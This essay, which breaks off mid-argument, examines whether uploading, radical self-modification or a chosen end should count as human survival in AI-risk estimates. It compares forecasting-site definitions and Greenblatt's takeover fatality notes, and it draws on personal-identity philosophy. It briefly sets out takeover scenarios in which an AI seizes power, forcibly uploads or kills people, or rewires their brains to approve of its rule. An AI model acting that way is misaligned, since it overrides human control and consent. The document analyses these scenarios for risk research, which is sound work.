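# Whether uploading, chosen self-modification or a chosen end should count as human survival in estimates of AI risk

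## What is being asked when we ask whether humanity survives AI?

Estimates of the risk from advanced artificial intelligence are usually probabilities, such as a 10% chance of human extinction or a 50% chance that a person now living dies after AI systems seize power. Anyone who gives such a number has to know which futures count as extinction and which events count as death. This is easy for most futures, such as one in which an engineered plague kills everyone. It is harder when people continue as computer programs, change themselves until their old friends would not recognize them, or decide with full information that they have lived long enough.

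In one such future, a century from now, no biological human is alive but ten billion uploads are, each a computer emulation of a particular human brain. They work, quarrel and remember their childhoods, and nearly all say they chose this. Would this future count as human extinction?

Suppose there are ten billion uploads and no living members of *Homo sapiens*. A biologist could say that humanity is extinct. Someone who thinks the uploads are the same people who once had bodies would find the question odd, because on that view hardly anybody has died. An intermediate view is that the original people are all dead but the uploads are their successors.

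A forecaster has to choose among these answers to estimate the probability of extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that she gives 15% to futures in which AI kills everyone outright and 10% to futures like this one. Her probability of extinction is 15% or 25%, depending on whether she counts the second group as extinction, even though she expects the same events either way.

### The contested outcomes

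Digital continuation is the claim that a person lives on as their upload. It is the outcome in the example and the one with the largest philosophical literature.

Radical self-modification is a change to one's own mind or body so large that it is doubtful whether the same person, or a human, remains. A woman might spend two centuries replacing her body, editing out fear and jealousy, and enlarging her memory, until none of her original concerns interest her. Even if she approved every step, the woman who took the first one might have been horrified by the result.

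Another case is a chosen end, in which people who know they could go on living decide not to. One person can make this choice, and in principle a whole population can too.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had to decide how to count all of these outcomes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in September 2025. He guesses that if AI systems took power, about half of living people would die, averaging over the ways things might go, and that literal extinction would be about 25% likely. His footnotes exclude the contested outcomes from the extinction figure if people chose them knowingly. For uploads, he also accepts consent on reflection, meaning approval that a person would give after learning and thinking enough, whether or not they gave it beforehand.

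Those rulings depend heavily on consent, so it matters that the ten billion uploads only *say* they chose. Everyone would say the same if an AI had rewired their brains to approve of its rule, a case Greenblatt counts as death.

Uploading matters to estimates of AI risk because some of the futures in which people "survive" an AI takeover may be ones in which they survive as uploads, if that counts as survival. An AI that had taken over and cared only slightly about keeping humans around could preserve the Earth or keep people only as uploads. Greenblatt thinks the first would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, and the second might take more like a trillionth. The less the AI cares, the more attractive uploading becomes.

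### What an upload is

An upload is a running computer emulation of a particular person's brain, which engineers would make by scanning that brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the brain's outputs by the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation need only get the outputs right.

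They contrast emulation with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if someone asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that there is none. A future with ten billion diary-trained chatbots would be very different from one with ten billion emulations, and far fewer people would be tempted to call it survival.

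David Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014) describes the main ways to upload a mind to a computer. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and work through it layer by layer, recording where the neurons are and how they connect. They then load this record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny robots enter the living brain. Each attaches to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and connections, takes its place, and moves on to the next. A computer outside the skull may do the replaced neuron's work, linked by radio to the rest of the brain. This continues until no original neuron is left. The person is awake throughout and need not notice anything.

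Destructive and gradual uploading could end in the same program. Only the destructive route includes a moment when the brain is gone and the program is not yet running, so one can coherently hold that a person survives gradual uploading but dies in destructive uploading. Chalmers also considers a scan that leaves the brain intact, so that the original and the upload exist side by side, but he saw no technology on the horizon that could do this.

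According to Chalmers, many expect destructive uploading to come first. Present-day brain mapping supports that expectation because it also destroys the brain. To trace individual connections, researchers wait until the animal or person is dead, fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that everyone will upload nondestructively, and they have to decide whether destructive uploading counts as survival.

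### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody has uploaded a human being or come close. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In September 2026, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues) described a supercomputer simulation that matches a human brain only in size, with 86 billion neurons. The team drew its wiring at random from statistics based on MRI scans, so it does not reproduce any particular person's brain, and its connections cannot change with experience.

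A recent claim about a fruit fly shows why announcements in this field need checking. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said that it had uploaded a fly. Eon had joined an existing, much simplified model of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons to an existing virtual body, which came with its own controllers for walking and grooming. The rebuttal *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a few lines of script in place of the brain (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced a video much like Eon's. Researchers have not uploaded even the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring diagram has been complete for years, as the doctoral student Davy Deng notes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. The "digital twin" of the human brain in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) is an AI model that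 Stanford's team plans to train on brain recordings from about 100 people, rather than an upload.

The Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates that simulating the brain of a fly or a larval zebrafish is three to eight years away, and a human brain "a few decades". Those estimates may be a poor guide to progress after an AI takeover, when systems far more capable than today's could be doing the engineering.

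### One person, humanity, and whether it is good

People who know every physical fact about the ten billion uploads can still disagree about whether humanity survived, and their disagreements are often about different things.

One question is whether an individual survives. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, imagines a dying patient who is offered the chance to have their brain scanned and its contents moved to a server. The patient wants to know, "will I still be there?" Chalmers splits this into two questions: will the upload be conscious, and will it be me? The answer to the first can be yes while the answer to the second is no. If you had a perfect twin, alike down to the last molecule, your twin would be conscious in just the way you are, but if someone killed you, you would still be dead. The twin is exactly similar to you but lacks what philosophers call numerical identity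 with you, which means being one and the same individual over time.

Whether humanity survives is a question about a group, and a group can outlast all of its current members. Even without a catastrophe, practically everyone now alive will have died within 130 years, mostly of old age and its diseases, and nobody calls that extinction. On some views of identity, the members could also outlast the group. If everyone on Earth uploaded gradually and each person survived the process, no one would have died, but there would be no members of *Homo sapiens* left.

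If uploads do not count as a continuation of humanity, the reason has to be something other than that they are not the original people, since our great-grandchildren will not be us either. People who are convinced that an upload is a mere copy tend to conclude that a world of uploads is a world after human extinction, but this does not follow from that alone.

Whether the outcome is good is a separate question. Redwood Research's notes include the possibility of an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps humans alive in a shelter. Humanity and its individual members would have survived, but hardly anyone would call that a success. Conversely, humanity could end by choice after ten thousand good years, if the last few million people, healthy and under no pressure, agreed to have no more children and to die when they chose. Some would consider this a terrible waste and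 others a fitting end, and no biological fact would settle the disagreement.

Whether an outcome is good is also a separate question from whether the individual survives. A person can live on in a state worse than death, a possibility that Greenblatt notes his death count leaves out. And a father who believes that the uploading scan will kill him might still go through with it because he thinks it worthwhile for his children to have someone who remembers them and loves them as he did.

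### The terms that forecasters use

The usual terms for AI risk combine these questions in different ways, so the same future can fall under one term but not another.

| Term | Meaning | Ten billion uploads, no biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power | Depends on whether AIs or uploads hold the power |
| Biological extinction | No living members of *Homo sapiens* remain | Yes |
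| Lineage extinction | No humans remain and no descendants of humans either; uploads and altered humans count as descendants | No |
| Total extinction | No intelligent life that originated on Earth remains, AI included if it counts as life | No |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humans lose control of their future for good, whether or not they stay alive | Depends on who governs, and on whether uploads are humans |
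| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential | Depends on which kind of extinction is meant, and on what the potential was for |

The first row's question about power also depends on the status of uploads. Greenblatt excludes from "takeover" any future in which emulated minds hold an appreciable share of the power. He also excludes power that AIs obtain by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deal. If the ten billion uploads run their own affairs, their world falls outside his estimate regardless of who is counted as dead. A critic who regards uploads as machines with other people's memories could conclude that machines control everything in that same world.

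Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these terms and the hardest to apply. To decide whether humanity has lost most of its potential, someone must first make a moral judgement about what that potential was. Biological extinction requires no such judgement, because a census could in principle confirm it.

Most public estimates use an even looser term, p(doom), which informally means a person's probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, defines it as a best guess at the chance of an "existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario", and adds that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The article lists Elon Musk at around 20%, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25%. These similar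 figures may be estimates of different outcomes, and none comes with a statement of whether uploaded people would count as survivors.

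## How do published risk estimates define death and extinction?

Some estimates state who would count as a survivor, usually in a footnote or in the rules for settling a bet. Forecasting sites have the most exact definitions because they eventually have to decide which forecasts were right.

### Counting living bodies

About 1,800 people have answered jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Its rules define a human as a biological creature that either descends from humans of around the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births, or could mate with one of those humans and produce viable offspring. The rules exclude AIs, "ems" (emulated minds, or uploads) and genetically engineered beings of a different species that grew up in artificial wombs. Humans count as extinct only if the people who run Metaculus know of no living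 human anywhere in the observable universe.

The birth condition is broad enough that if women go on giving birth for a million years, their last descendants will count as human, however little they resemble us. A child with ordinary genes who came out of an artificial womb fails the birth condition but meets the interbreeding condition. Someone who was born in the usual way and then rebuilt herself over two centuries stays human as long as she is still a "biological creature", and the rules set no limit on how much of her may be machinery. An upload doesn't count as human because it isn't "biological", whether or not the person chose it and however gradual the process was.

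Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a market on whether any human will be alive on 1 January 2030. The user jack created it, copying the definition from Metaculus. People often joke that nobody who bets on extinction in such markets can collect, and *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) makes the same point in a footnote. But jack noticed that if everyone uploaded, the market would resolve as extinction because no biological humans would remain, and the people who bet on extinction could collect.

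The rule makes the bet easier to settle, though it sounds absurd. The site can check for living bodies and doesn't have to decide whether the winners are the same people who placed the bets.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, used a different threshold. It brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to argue in teams. According to Rose Hadshar, its main question on AI was whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given year. lbiii's Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024) uses the same threshold. If an AI killed nearly everyone but kept 4,000 people alive in a shelter, this question would resolve as "yes", while the older Metaculus question would resolve as survival.

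The tournament defines "human" most clearly in another question, which asks in what year humanity will go extinct. Bridget Williams reports that this definition keeps the two Metaculus conditions and also counts a creature as human if at least half of 100 randomly chosen biology professors from 2022 would identify it as *Homo*. This addition could include some altered humans who can no longer interbreed with us, but not uploads, because only biological creatures are eligible. One disagreement among the forecasters who answered the question was whether technology would give rise to post-human beings. A forecaster who expected this could name an early year for extinction without expecting anyone to come to harm.

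None of these rules defines death. The tournament had a separate question about catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of humans dying within five years, but that definition doesn't specify whether a person whose brain is destructively scanned has died. If they have, a popular AI-run uploading service could cause a catastrophe even if every customer used it willingly. Hadshar also notes that in a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants about "human extinction" without giving further details.

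### Counting successors

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct...*, a market by the user Isaac King, has a more inclusive rule. In 2100, King plans to poll philosophers, superforecasters, superintelligences and any other entities considered experts by then. The question is what probability people in 2023 should have given to smarter-than-human AI making humanity extinct, or inflicting a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. King adds in brackets that humanity includes "any non-biological successors that biological humans voluntarily turned into".

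So willing uploads count as human in this market, but on a plain reading unwilling ones do not. King doesn't explain "voluntarily", so it is unclear whether people count if they never agreed to uploading but are glad of it afterwards. "Turned into" excludes AIs that people build and hand the world over to before dying out, because nobody turned into those AIs. Someone who believes that an upload is only a copy would say that nobody can turn into one, so the bracket implicitly assumes that a person can survive as an upload. It also leaves out people who engineer themselves into a new biological species, though King presumably meant to include them.

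Lineage extinction doesn't depend on consent, because people uploaded by force are as much descendants of humans as people uploaded willingly. If an AI kills every human and builds its own civilisation, that is lineage extinction but not total extinction, since intelligent life from Earth still exists. The same is true if a plague kills every human but gorillas survive and later evolve into a species that builds cities.

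In March 2025 these two meanings conflicted in a week-long online debate among effective altruists, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can. Participants had to say whether it was better to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which "we" survive, and a note to the debate statement specified that "we" meant "earth-originating intelligent life". Read literally, this counts most AI safety work as improving the futures in which we survive. A superintelligence that killed every human would itself be a survivor, so someone who thinks preventing this is the most important task in the world would have to vote for improving those futures. One participant asked what to do if you don't think AI counts as life, in which case the same takeover would be total extinction.

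### Greenblatt's definition of death

Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover are unusual in defining death as well as extinction. Greenblatt counts it as death when an AI modifies someone without their informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as death, or worse. The definition also covers changes made without informed consent that effectively turn someone into an extremely different person, for instance by altering their preferences so much that they go on to do very different things. If an AI turned an ambitious prosecutor into a contented gardener without her informed consent, she would count as dead under this definition, even if she would have considered the change much less bad than dying.

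Greenblatt doesn't count an upload as a death if the person would consent to it on reflection, but he adds that people may withhold that consent because they strongly dislike what happens to them *after* the upload. Suppose an AI scans two unwilling people in the same way, then gives one upload a good life and the other a miserable one. The first person may have survived the scan and the second died in it, although the same thing happened to both brains. This is a sensible enough way to count victims, but it isn't how people ordinarily use the word "dead". Greenblatt has conceded that it is messy to classify uploads that people didn't agree to but would accept on reflection, and in earlier discussions he called non-consensual uploading death without making an exception for such cases.

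Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if every human in the universe is dead in the sense above, the takeover caused it, and it happens within 300 years. If an AI kept humans alive for 400 years and then killed them, that would not count. He also sets aside futures in which the AI later simulates or otherwise creates humans who don't descend from anyone now living.

The exclusions for chosen endings have conditions too. If humans decide to cease, the decision must be informed and they must have been able to persist, so the exclusion doesn't cover a last generation that gives up because the AI has left it without food. Humans must also give informed consent if they turn themselves into "very inhuman beings". The footnote on extinction excludes people who knowingly choose to stop, but the footnote on death doesn't mention them. If half the population made that choice a decade after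 a takeover, it is unclear whether he would count them among the dead.

### Counting lost potential

Bostrom first defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes the later versions. By 2012, Bostrom's definition referred to "premature" extinction and the potential for "desirable future development". *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

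Bostrom and Ord both use "humanity" to cover more than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom writes that if our species evolved or modified itself until it could no longer interbreed with people like us, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to, and he describes moral agency as being responsive to moral reasons and argument. Taken literally, his definition would include an AI that humans had built and that could be argued out of doing something wrong.

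In his 2002 paper, Bostrom says that staying as we are could be an existential disaster. He uses the term "crunch" for a future in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, meaning a society of greatly enhanced beings that we might one day become. If eight billion healthy, unmodified humans lived under a world government that had permanently stopped technological progress, the outcome would clearly count as survival on Metaculus but as an existential disaster under Bostrom's definition.

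Bostrom treats uploads both as survivors and as a threat in the same paper. He assumes that successful uploading preserves the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. But in one of his scenarios, a single upload makes itself smarter, uses that intelligence to improve itself further, and eventually rules the world and prevents anyone else from uploading. Greenblatt's definition of AI takeover would exclude this scenario because an emulated mind holds the power.

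Bostrom also says that if people became "illuminated" and decided together to die or stop reproducing, this would count as an existential disaster if they were wrong that it is better not to exist, but not if they were right. Applying this rule requires first deciding whether life is worth living.

A definition based on value can make ordinary deaths matter in a way that the bodily definitions don't. Bostrom points out that many of us want very much not to die, so one might call a future desirable only if it contains as many as possible of the people now alive. On that premise, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would be a major existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today would have died before it, unless life extension or frozen storage had saved them. He leaves open whether to accept the premise.

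Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers several definitions. She thinks the best one based on extinction is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The word "premature" is needed because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever we do. "Sentient" means that an AI civilisation without feelings would not be enough to avoid extinction. But she finds this definition too narrow for people who also worry about permanent tyranny or a permanent collapse into subsistence, so she also considers definitions that cover any event about as bad as premature extinction. One of these defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She notes that it can be impossible to verify at the time whether an event meets this definition. If an AI-assisted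 dictatorship seized the world, for example, no one could be certain that it was permanent, and if it fell after fifty years, it would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted a question that it could score. Josh Rosenberg explains in his forum posts (*All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*) that the institute wanted to stay close to Ord's definition but struggled to find satisfying criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia" and for the destruction of potential. It settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", which it defined as world GDP below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or a human population below one million. Either condition must begin before 2100 and last for a million years without a break.

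This definition is precise, though nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. It leaves out much of what Ord's phrase covers. If AIs permanently ruled over eight billion people and a flourishing economy, that would count as neither extinction nor collapse. A world of uploads would presumably have an enormous GDP, so whether it counted as either would depend on whether uploads belong to the "human population", as it did on Metaculus.

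Ord's definition is broader than the tournament's in most respects. Hadshar describes it as strictly broader, but it excludes at least one case that the tournament's includes. If AI reduced humanity to 4,000 people, who then recovered and went on to do everything they might have done, that would count as a "yes" in the tournament but not as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

### Extinction or disempowerment

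Surveys tend to combine two bad outcomes in one question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave some of them one of three versions of such a question. In the first, respondents estimated how likely advances in AI were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second kept that outcome but gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year limit to the first. A separate question, on the long-run impact of machines that can outperform people at every task, had "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as its worst category.

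"Similarly" means the disempowerment has to be about as permanent and severe as extinction, which is a high bar. "The human species" sounds biological, but the question leaves open whether uploads count. The difference between the two causes would matter a good deal if advanced AI made uploading cheap and everyone chose to do it. Future AI advances would then have caused the disappearance of biological humans without anyone losing control of anything. The version about inability to control AI is the closest the survey comes to taking consent into account, probably by accident.

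*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, later adapted the first version of the wording and added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded". It lists this small change among the likely reasons the audience's answers differed from the researchers'.

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". This version does not compare the severity of the two outcomes or require AI to be the cause. Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public, and some explained how they had interpreted the question.

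One respondent would not count an outcome as disempowerment if "reflected human preferences maintain a major influence on the future", whether or not anyone like present-day humans is left. On that reading, a world of uploads or radically altered people would not be disempowerment as long as our considered wishes still helped to shape it. Another respondent took disempowerment to mean that humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. They distinguished this from a future in which we deliberately hand power to a successor species that shares much of what we value, even if AIs rather than humans are "calling the shots". Someone else saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment but thought such a future might still be good. Another comment was that the term is hard to define, since it isn't obvious how much control most of us have over our time even today.

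Suppose that in 2080 humanity votes to hand the world permanently to AIs that share its values. Under the question's literal wording, the answer is yes, because humans have lost power. The respondent who set deliberate succession apart would answer no. Estimates based on either reading would count as answers to the same question. The published results include comments from only a few of the 59 respondents, so we can't tell how the rest read it.

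In an exchange with Jhrosenberg about future questions on takeover, Greenblatt suggested a definition that accounts for deliberate succession. It requires that the AIs in control either were not intended by anyone as successors, or were intended as successors but turned out to be importantly misaligned. In the second case, the people who appointed them would later think it much better to have had better-aligned AIs or to have kept control. Greenblatt called it unfortunate that the wording has to be so complex.

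### Eight test cases

The table applies the main definitions to eight cases. "Yes" means the case counts as the outcome being defined. "Silent" means the wording doesn't settle the case, and "depends" means it does so only given some further fact or judgement. In cases where an AI acts by force, it is assumed to stay in charge afterwards. "Later approved" means people would also have accepted the upload on reflection, so an AI can't meet this condition by editing their opinions. The tournament column uses the definition of "human" that Williams reports.

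| Case | Metaculus (2017) | Tournament | King | Greenblatt | Lineage extinction | Total extinction | Lost potential | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uploads willingly | Yes | Silent | No | No | No | No | Depends | Silent |
| Forced uploading, later approved | Yes | Yes | Silent | No | No | No | Depends | Silent |
| Forced uploading, never approved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends | Yes |
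| An AI scans everyone by force, destroying their brains, and never runs the copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Silent | Silent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Everyone chooses to become non-human | Depends | Depends | No | No | No | No | Depends | Silent |
| Everyone knowingly chooses to stop | Yes | Silent | Silent | No | Yes | Depends | Depends | Silent |
| An AI takes over and humans live on | No | Only if fewer than 5,000 remain | Only if worse than extinction | No | No | No | Depends | Only if about as bad as extinction |
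| An AI kills everyone and replaces them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes |

Greenblatt's definition and lineage extinction can both count uploads as survivors, but they give opposite answers in two of the rows. If an AI uploads ten billion people who never come to accept it, humanity is extinct by Greenblatt's definition, while its lineage continues with ten billion members. If those people instead choose, with full information, to stop living, the lineage ends, but this does not count as extinction under Greenblatt's definition.

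Most of the gaps in how these definitions treat willing uploading and chosen endings come from the word "cause" or something close to it. The tournament, King and AI Impacts all cover what AI brings about, but none of them has a rule for cases in which AI supplies the means and people make the choice. If an AI invents a painless way to die and everyone eventually uses it, forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether the AI caused the extinction. The 2017 Metaculus question doesn't have this problem because it covers extinction from any cause.

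The stored copies may be the most important gap, since storing people would presumably take even fewer resources than running them. Greenblatt thinks that an AI might keep humans because it expects to trade with aliens who care about them, and such an AI might decide that stored scans are enough. His footnote describes an upload as "digitizing and emulating" a brain, but these people have only been digitized. They can't object to their treatment because they aren't running, but the AI could start them up in a thousand years. His definition doesn't make clear whether they are dead in the meantime or more like patients under a very long anaesthetic. A count of the human lineage has a similar problem, because it is unclear whether a file belongs to a population.

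The answer varies by definition even in the last row, where an AI has killed everyone and taken their place. Whether this is total extinction depends on whether the AI counts as life. Whether it is a loss of potential depends on what the AI will do with the world and, under Ord's wording, also on whether the AI is a moral agent that we gave rise to, in which case it might be part of humanity.

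## Would a person survive being uploaded?

Isaac King's market counts people who willingly upload as human, Greenblatt doesn't count them as deaths, and Metaculus counts only living bodies. Philosophers have long debated whether a person could survive being scanned and uploaded, mostly through thought experiments about teleporters.

The best-known story comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). A scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's brain and body while recording the state of every cell. The record is sent by radio to Mars, where a machine builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers starting the scan and has the same cut from that morning's shave. Some readers think the traveller survived and is now on Mars, while others think he died on Earth and someone exactly like him now has his memories. Destructive uploading is much the same, except that the record is used to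 run a mind on a computer instead of to build a new body.

### Three theories of survival

On the psychological view, a later person is you if her memories, intentions and character continue yours in the right way, roughly meaning that your mental states caused hers. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* describes a thought experiment that makes this view attractive. Surgeons remove and destroy every part of you except your brain, which they keep working normally. Your thoughts continue without a break, and it is hard to believe that you have died.

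People who hold this view disagree about what "the right way" is. The wide version allows any cause, so a data file can carry a person as well as living nerves can. The narrow version requires the cause to be a continuing brain, or at least a continuing piece of mental hardware. Weber thinks the narrow version is probably the standard theory of personal identity, if there is one.

The two versions give opposite answers about destructive uploading. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, a Caltech philosophy thesis, Taveira (2025) imagines a car-crash victim with hours to live who can either upload or have a dangerous operation to move her brain into a new body. Taveira recommends the upload, but on the narrow version that means choosing certain death over an operation she might survive.

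The biological view starts from the fact that we are animals, as Olson points out in *To be human is to be animal*. On this view, you survive for as long as that animal is alive, whether or not it has a mind, so you would still exist in a permanent vegetative state. But you could not be moved to a computer, because sending information about an animal does not move the animal.

Those who hold the biological view disagree about how much of its brain the animal needs to survive. Some say it cannot outlive its brainstem, which controls breathing and heartbeat. Others say it survives as long as its working brain does. Parfit describes a related theory, the Physical Criterion, on which you survive if enough of your brain continues to exist to be the brain of a living person and this continuity doesn't branch into two.

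According to the further-fact view, something beyond body and memory, such as a soul, makes somebody who they are, though bodies and memories are good evidence of it. Gäb doesn't argue for souls, but he ends up with a similar uncertainty about uploading. He thinks he could have been a Polynesian fisherman in the eighteenth century, with a different body and a different mind, and still have been himself. What he calls the minimal self, the quality that makes an experience *mine*, would have stayed the same. Suppose a cable made your brain mirror his, so that you both saw the same flower and felt the same about it. There would still be two experiences, one his and one yours. Gäb says we have no theory of what produces this difference, so we don't know whether his minimal self would survive an upload.

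Gäb is nevertheless sure that it lasts from one day to the next, because his experiences keep feeling like his. An upload of him would be just as sure for the same reason, and he accepts that the upload might be wrong. By that standard, he can't rule out that someone new took his place last night.

The table shows what the theories imply for three kinds of uploading, assuming that the upload is conscious.

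| Theory | Destructive uploading | Gradual uploading | A scan that leaves the original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, wide | Survives | Survives | Two people have a claim to be the original |
| Psychological, narrow | Dies | Survives, if the rebuilt brain is still the same brain | Survives as the biological original |
| Biological | Dies | Survives while the organism lives | Survives as the biological original |
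| Further-fact | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Weber notes that on the standard form of the biological view, the brain isn't essential to survival. Tiny robots could gradually replace someone's whole brain with a computer, and the person would survive as a living body with a computer in its head. If the computer sat outside the skull and controlled the body by radio, the person would still be the body. If somebody later let the body die and left the program running, the person would die with the body.

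### Two copies of one person

Olson's *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* sets out the main argument against uploading as survival, which relies on the fact that two computers can run the same file. Suppose technicians destructively scan a woman called Ada and run the resulting file on two computers at once, one in London and one in Tokyo.

1. If uploading preserves Ada, the London upload is Ada.
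2. The Tokyo upload came from the same scan in the same way, so it has exactly as good a claim. Choosing one of them would be arbitrary.
3. If both are Ada, they are the same person as each other. (If *x = y* and *x = z*, then *y = z*.)
4. They are not the same person. One could be in pain while the other sleeps, and someone could delete one and leave the other running.
5. So neither of them is Ada.
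6. Starting the computer in Tokyo did nothing to the one in London. So the London upload would not have been Ada even if the technicians had never made a second copy.

Defenders of the psychological view commonly accept every step except the last. They say that a person survives by psychological continuity *as long as it doesn't branch*. A single upload would be Ada, but if there were two, neither would be her.

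Olson objects that this rule is arbitrary and gives implausible results when a scan does no damage. Ada lies down in something like an MRI machine, gets up and goes home. If a computer somewhere starts running her scan, two people are now psychologically continuous with the Ada who lay down. Under the rule, neither of them is Ada, so she has died. Olson adds that, for all he knows, Martians are scanning him as he writes, so the rule implies that he could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence without anyone noticing, including his replacement.

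A natural fix is a closest-continuer theory, which says that Ada survives as whichever later person is most closely related to her. She is then the person who gets up from the scanner with her body, or the upload if the scan destroys her body. Chalmers notes that some will find this unacceptable, because Ada's survival then depends on whether somebody else exists. The theory also doesn't settle whether she is the London or the Tokyo upload, because both are equally closely related to her. Olson objects that the theory relies on bodily continuity when her body survives the scan, after treating it as unnecessary for ordinary uploading.

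Both copies could also be Ada, if a person can be in two places at once, as a novel can. Two readers can each own *Middlemarch*, and if one burns her copy, the novel still exists. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects of this kind, which the leading theories of personal identity deny. The comparison seems strained once the copies diverge, because the London upload could be in agony while the other is well, and that would be little comfort to her.

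Because of the duplication argument, anyone who thinks that uploading preserves numerical identity has to accept one of two odd claims: that survival can depend on events elsewhere, or that one person can be two people. The argument does not prove that a single upload is a different person from the original.

### Does it matter whether the upload is you?

Parfit replies that what matters is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, not identity, and that one person can have this continuity with two later people. People can survive a stroke that destroys half the brain. So if surgeons moved one half of Ada's brain into a new body and the other half died, she would plausibly survive. Now suppose that both halves survive, in different bodies. The two resulting people can't both be Ada, for the reason already given, but each has the same continuity with her that a lone survivor would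 have had. It would be strange if the second half's survival made the operation as bad as death.

Parfit applies this view to a variant of his own teleporter, the Branch-Line Case. A new scanner records the traveller without destroying him but damages his heart, leaving him only a few days to live. He talks by video to his replica on Mars, who promises to love his wife, care for his children and finish his book. Parfit holds that the man's prospect is not nearly as bad as ordinary death, though most people would say that the man is about to die and that the promises are only a consolation. In Parfit's view, being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival".

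Parfit later admitted that he would find this hard to believe if he were the one about to die. The man on Earth will not see Mars or read the finished book. Gäb agrees that personal identity isn't what matters, but he does not find this reassuring. He wants to know whether any of the future experiences will be his, which he can't learn from a list of psychological connections. He doesn't care whether someone in the future has his memories.

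Another worry is that uploading might be "about as good as ordinary survival" only because ordinary survival is worth less than we think. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises a related problem for people who hope to become posthuman. If they treat identity as just a matter of patterns, they can explain how they might survive but must then explain why anyone should want to survive in that sense. If they keep the ordinary idea of identity, it is easy to see why they want to survive but hard to see how they could.

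If the original and the upload both carry on what mattered in Ada's life, there is also the practical problem of which one owns her house. Chalmers thinks it is natural to say that the biological one does, which is uncomfortable for anyone who gives the two equal status. He still considers the comparison with a divided brain the best reply an optimist about uploading can give.

Parfit's claim gives forecasters a reason to separate how many people die from how bad that is. Suppose an AI destructively scanned everyone on Earth and started two copies of each person. On his view, none of the originals would still exist, but they would have lost little of what makes death worth fearing. A count of eight billion deaths would be accurate but very misleading about how bad the outcome was. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) considers the same possibility, that uploading might serve our interests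 just as well even if it couldn't move us into a computer. Greenblatt's decision not to count uploads that people would accept is easier to defend as a judgement about how bad the outcome is than as a claim about identity, since what Ada would accept has no obvious bearing on whether the upload is Ada.

### One neuron at a time

The best argument that a person would survive uploading starts with a slower procedure. Chalmers imagines that engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that Dave dies in any particular month. If the man at the end of each month is the same man as at the start, then the man after 100 months, who has no biological brain left, is Dave. The duplication argument uses the same logic (if *a = b* and *b = c*, then *a = c*), but here it favours uploading.

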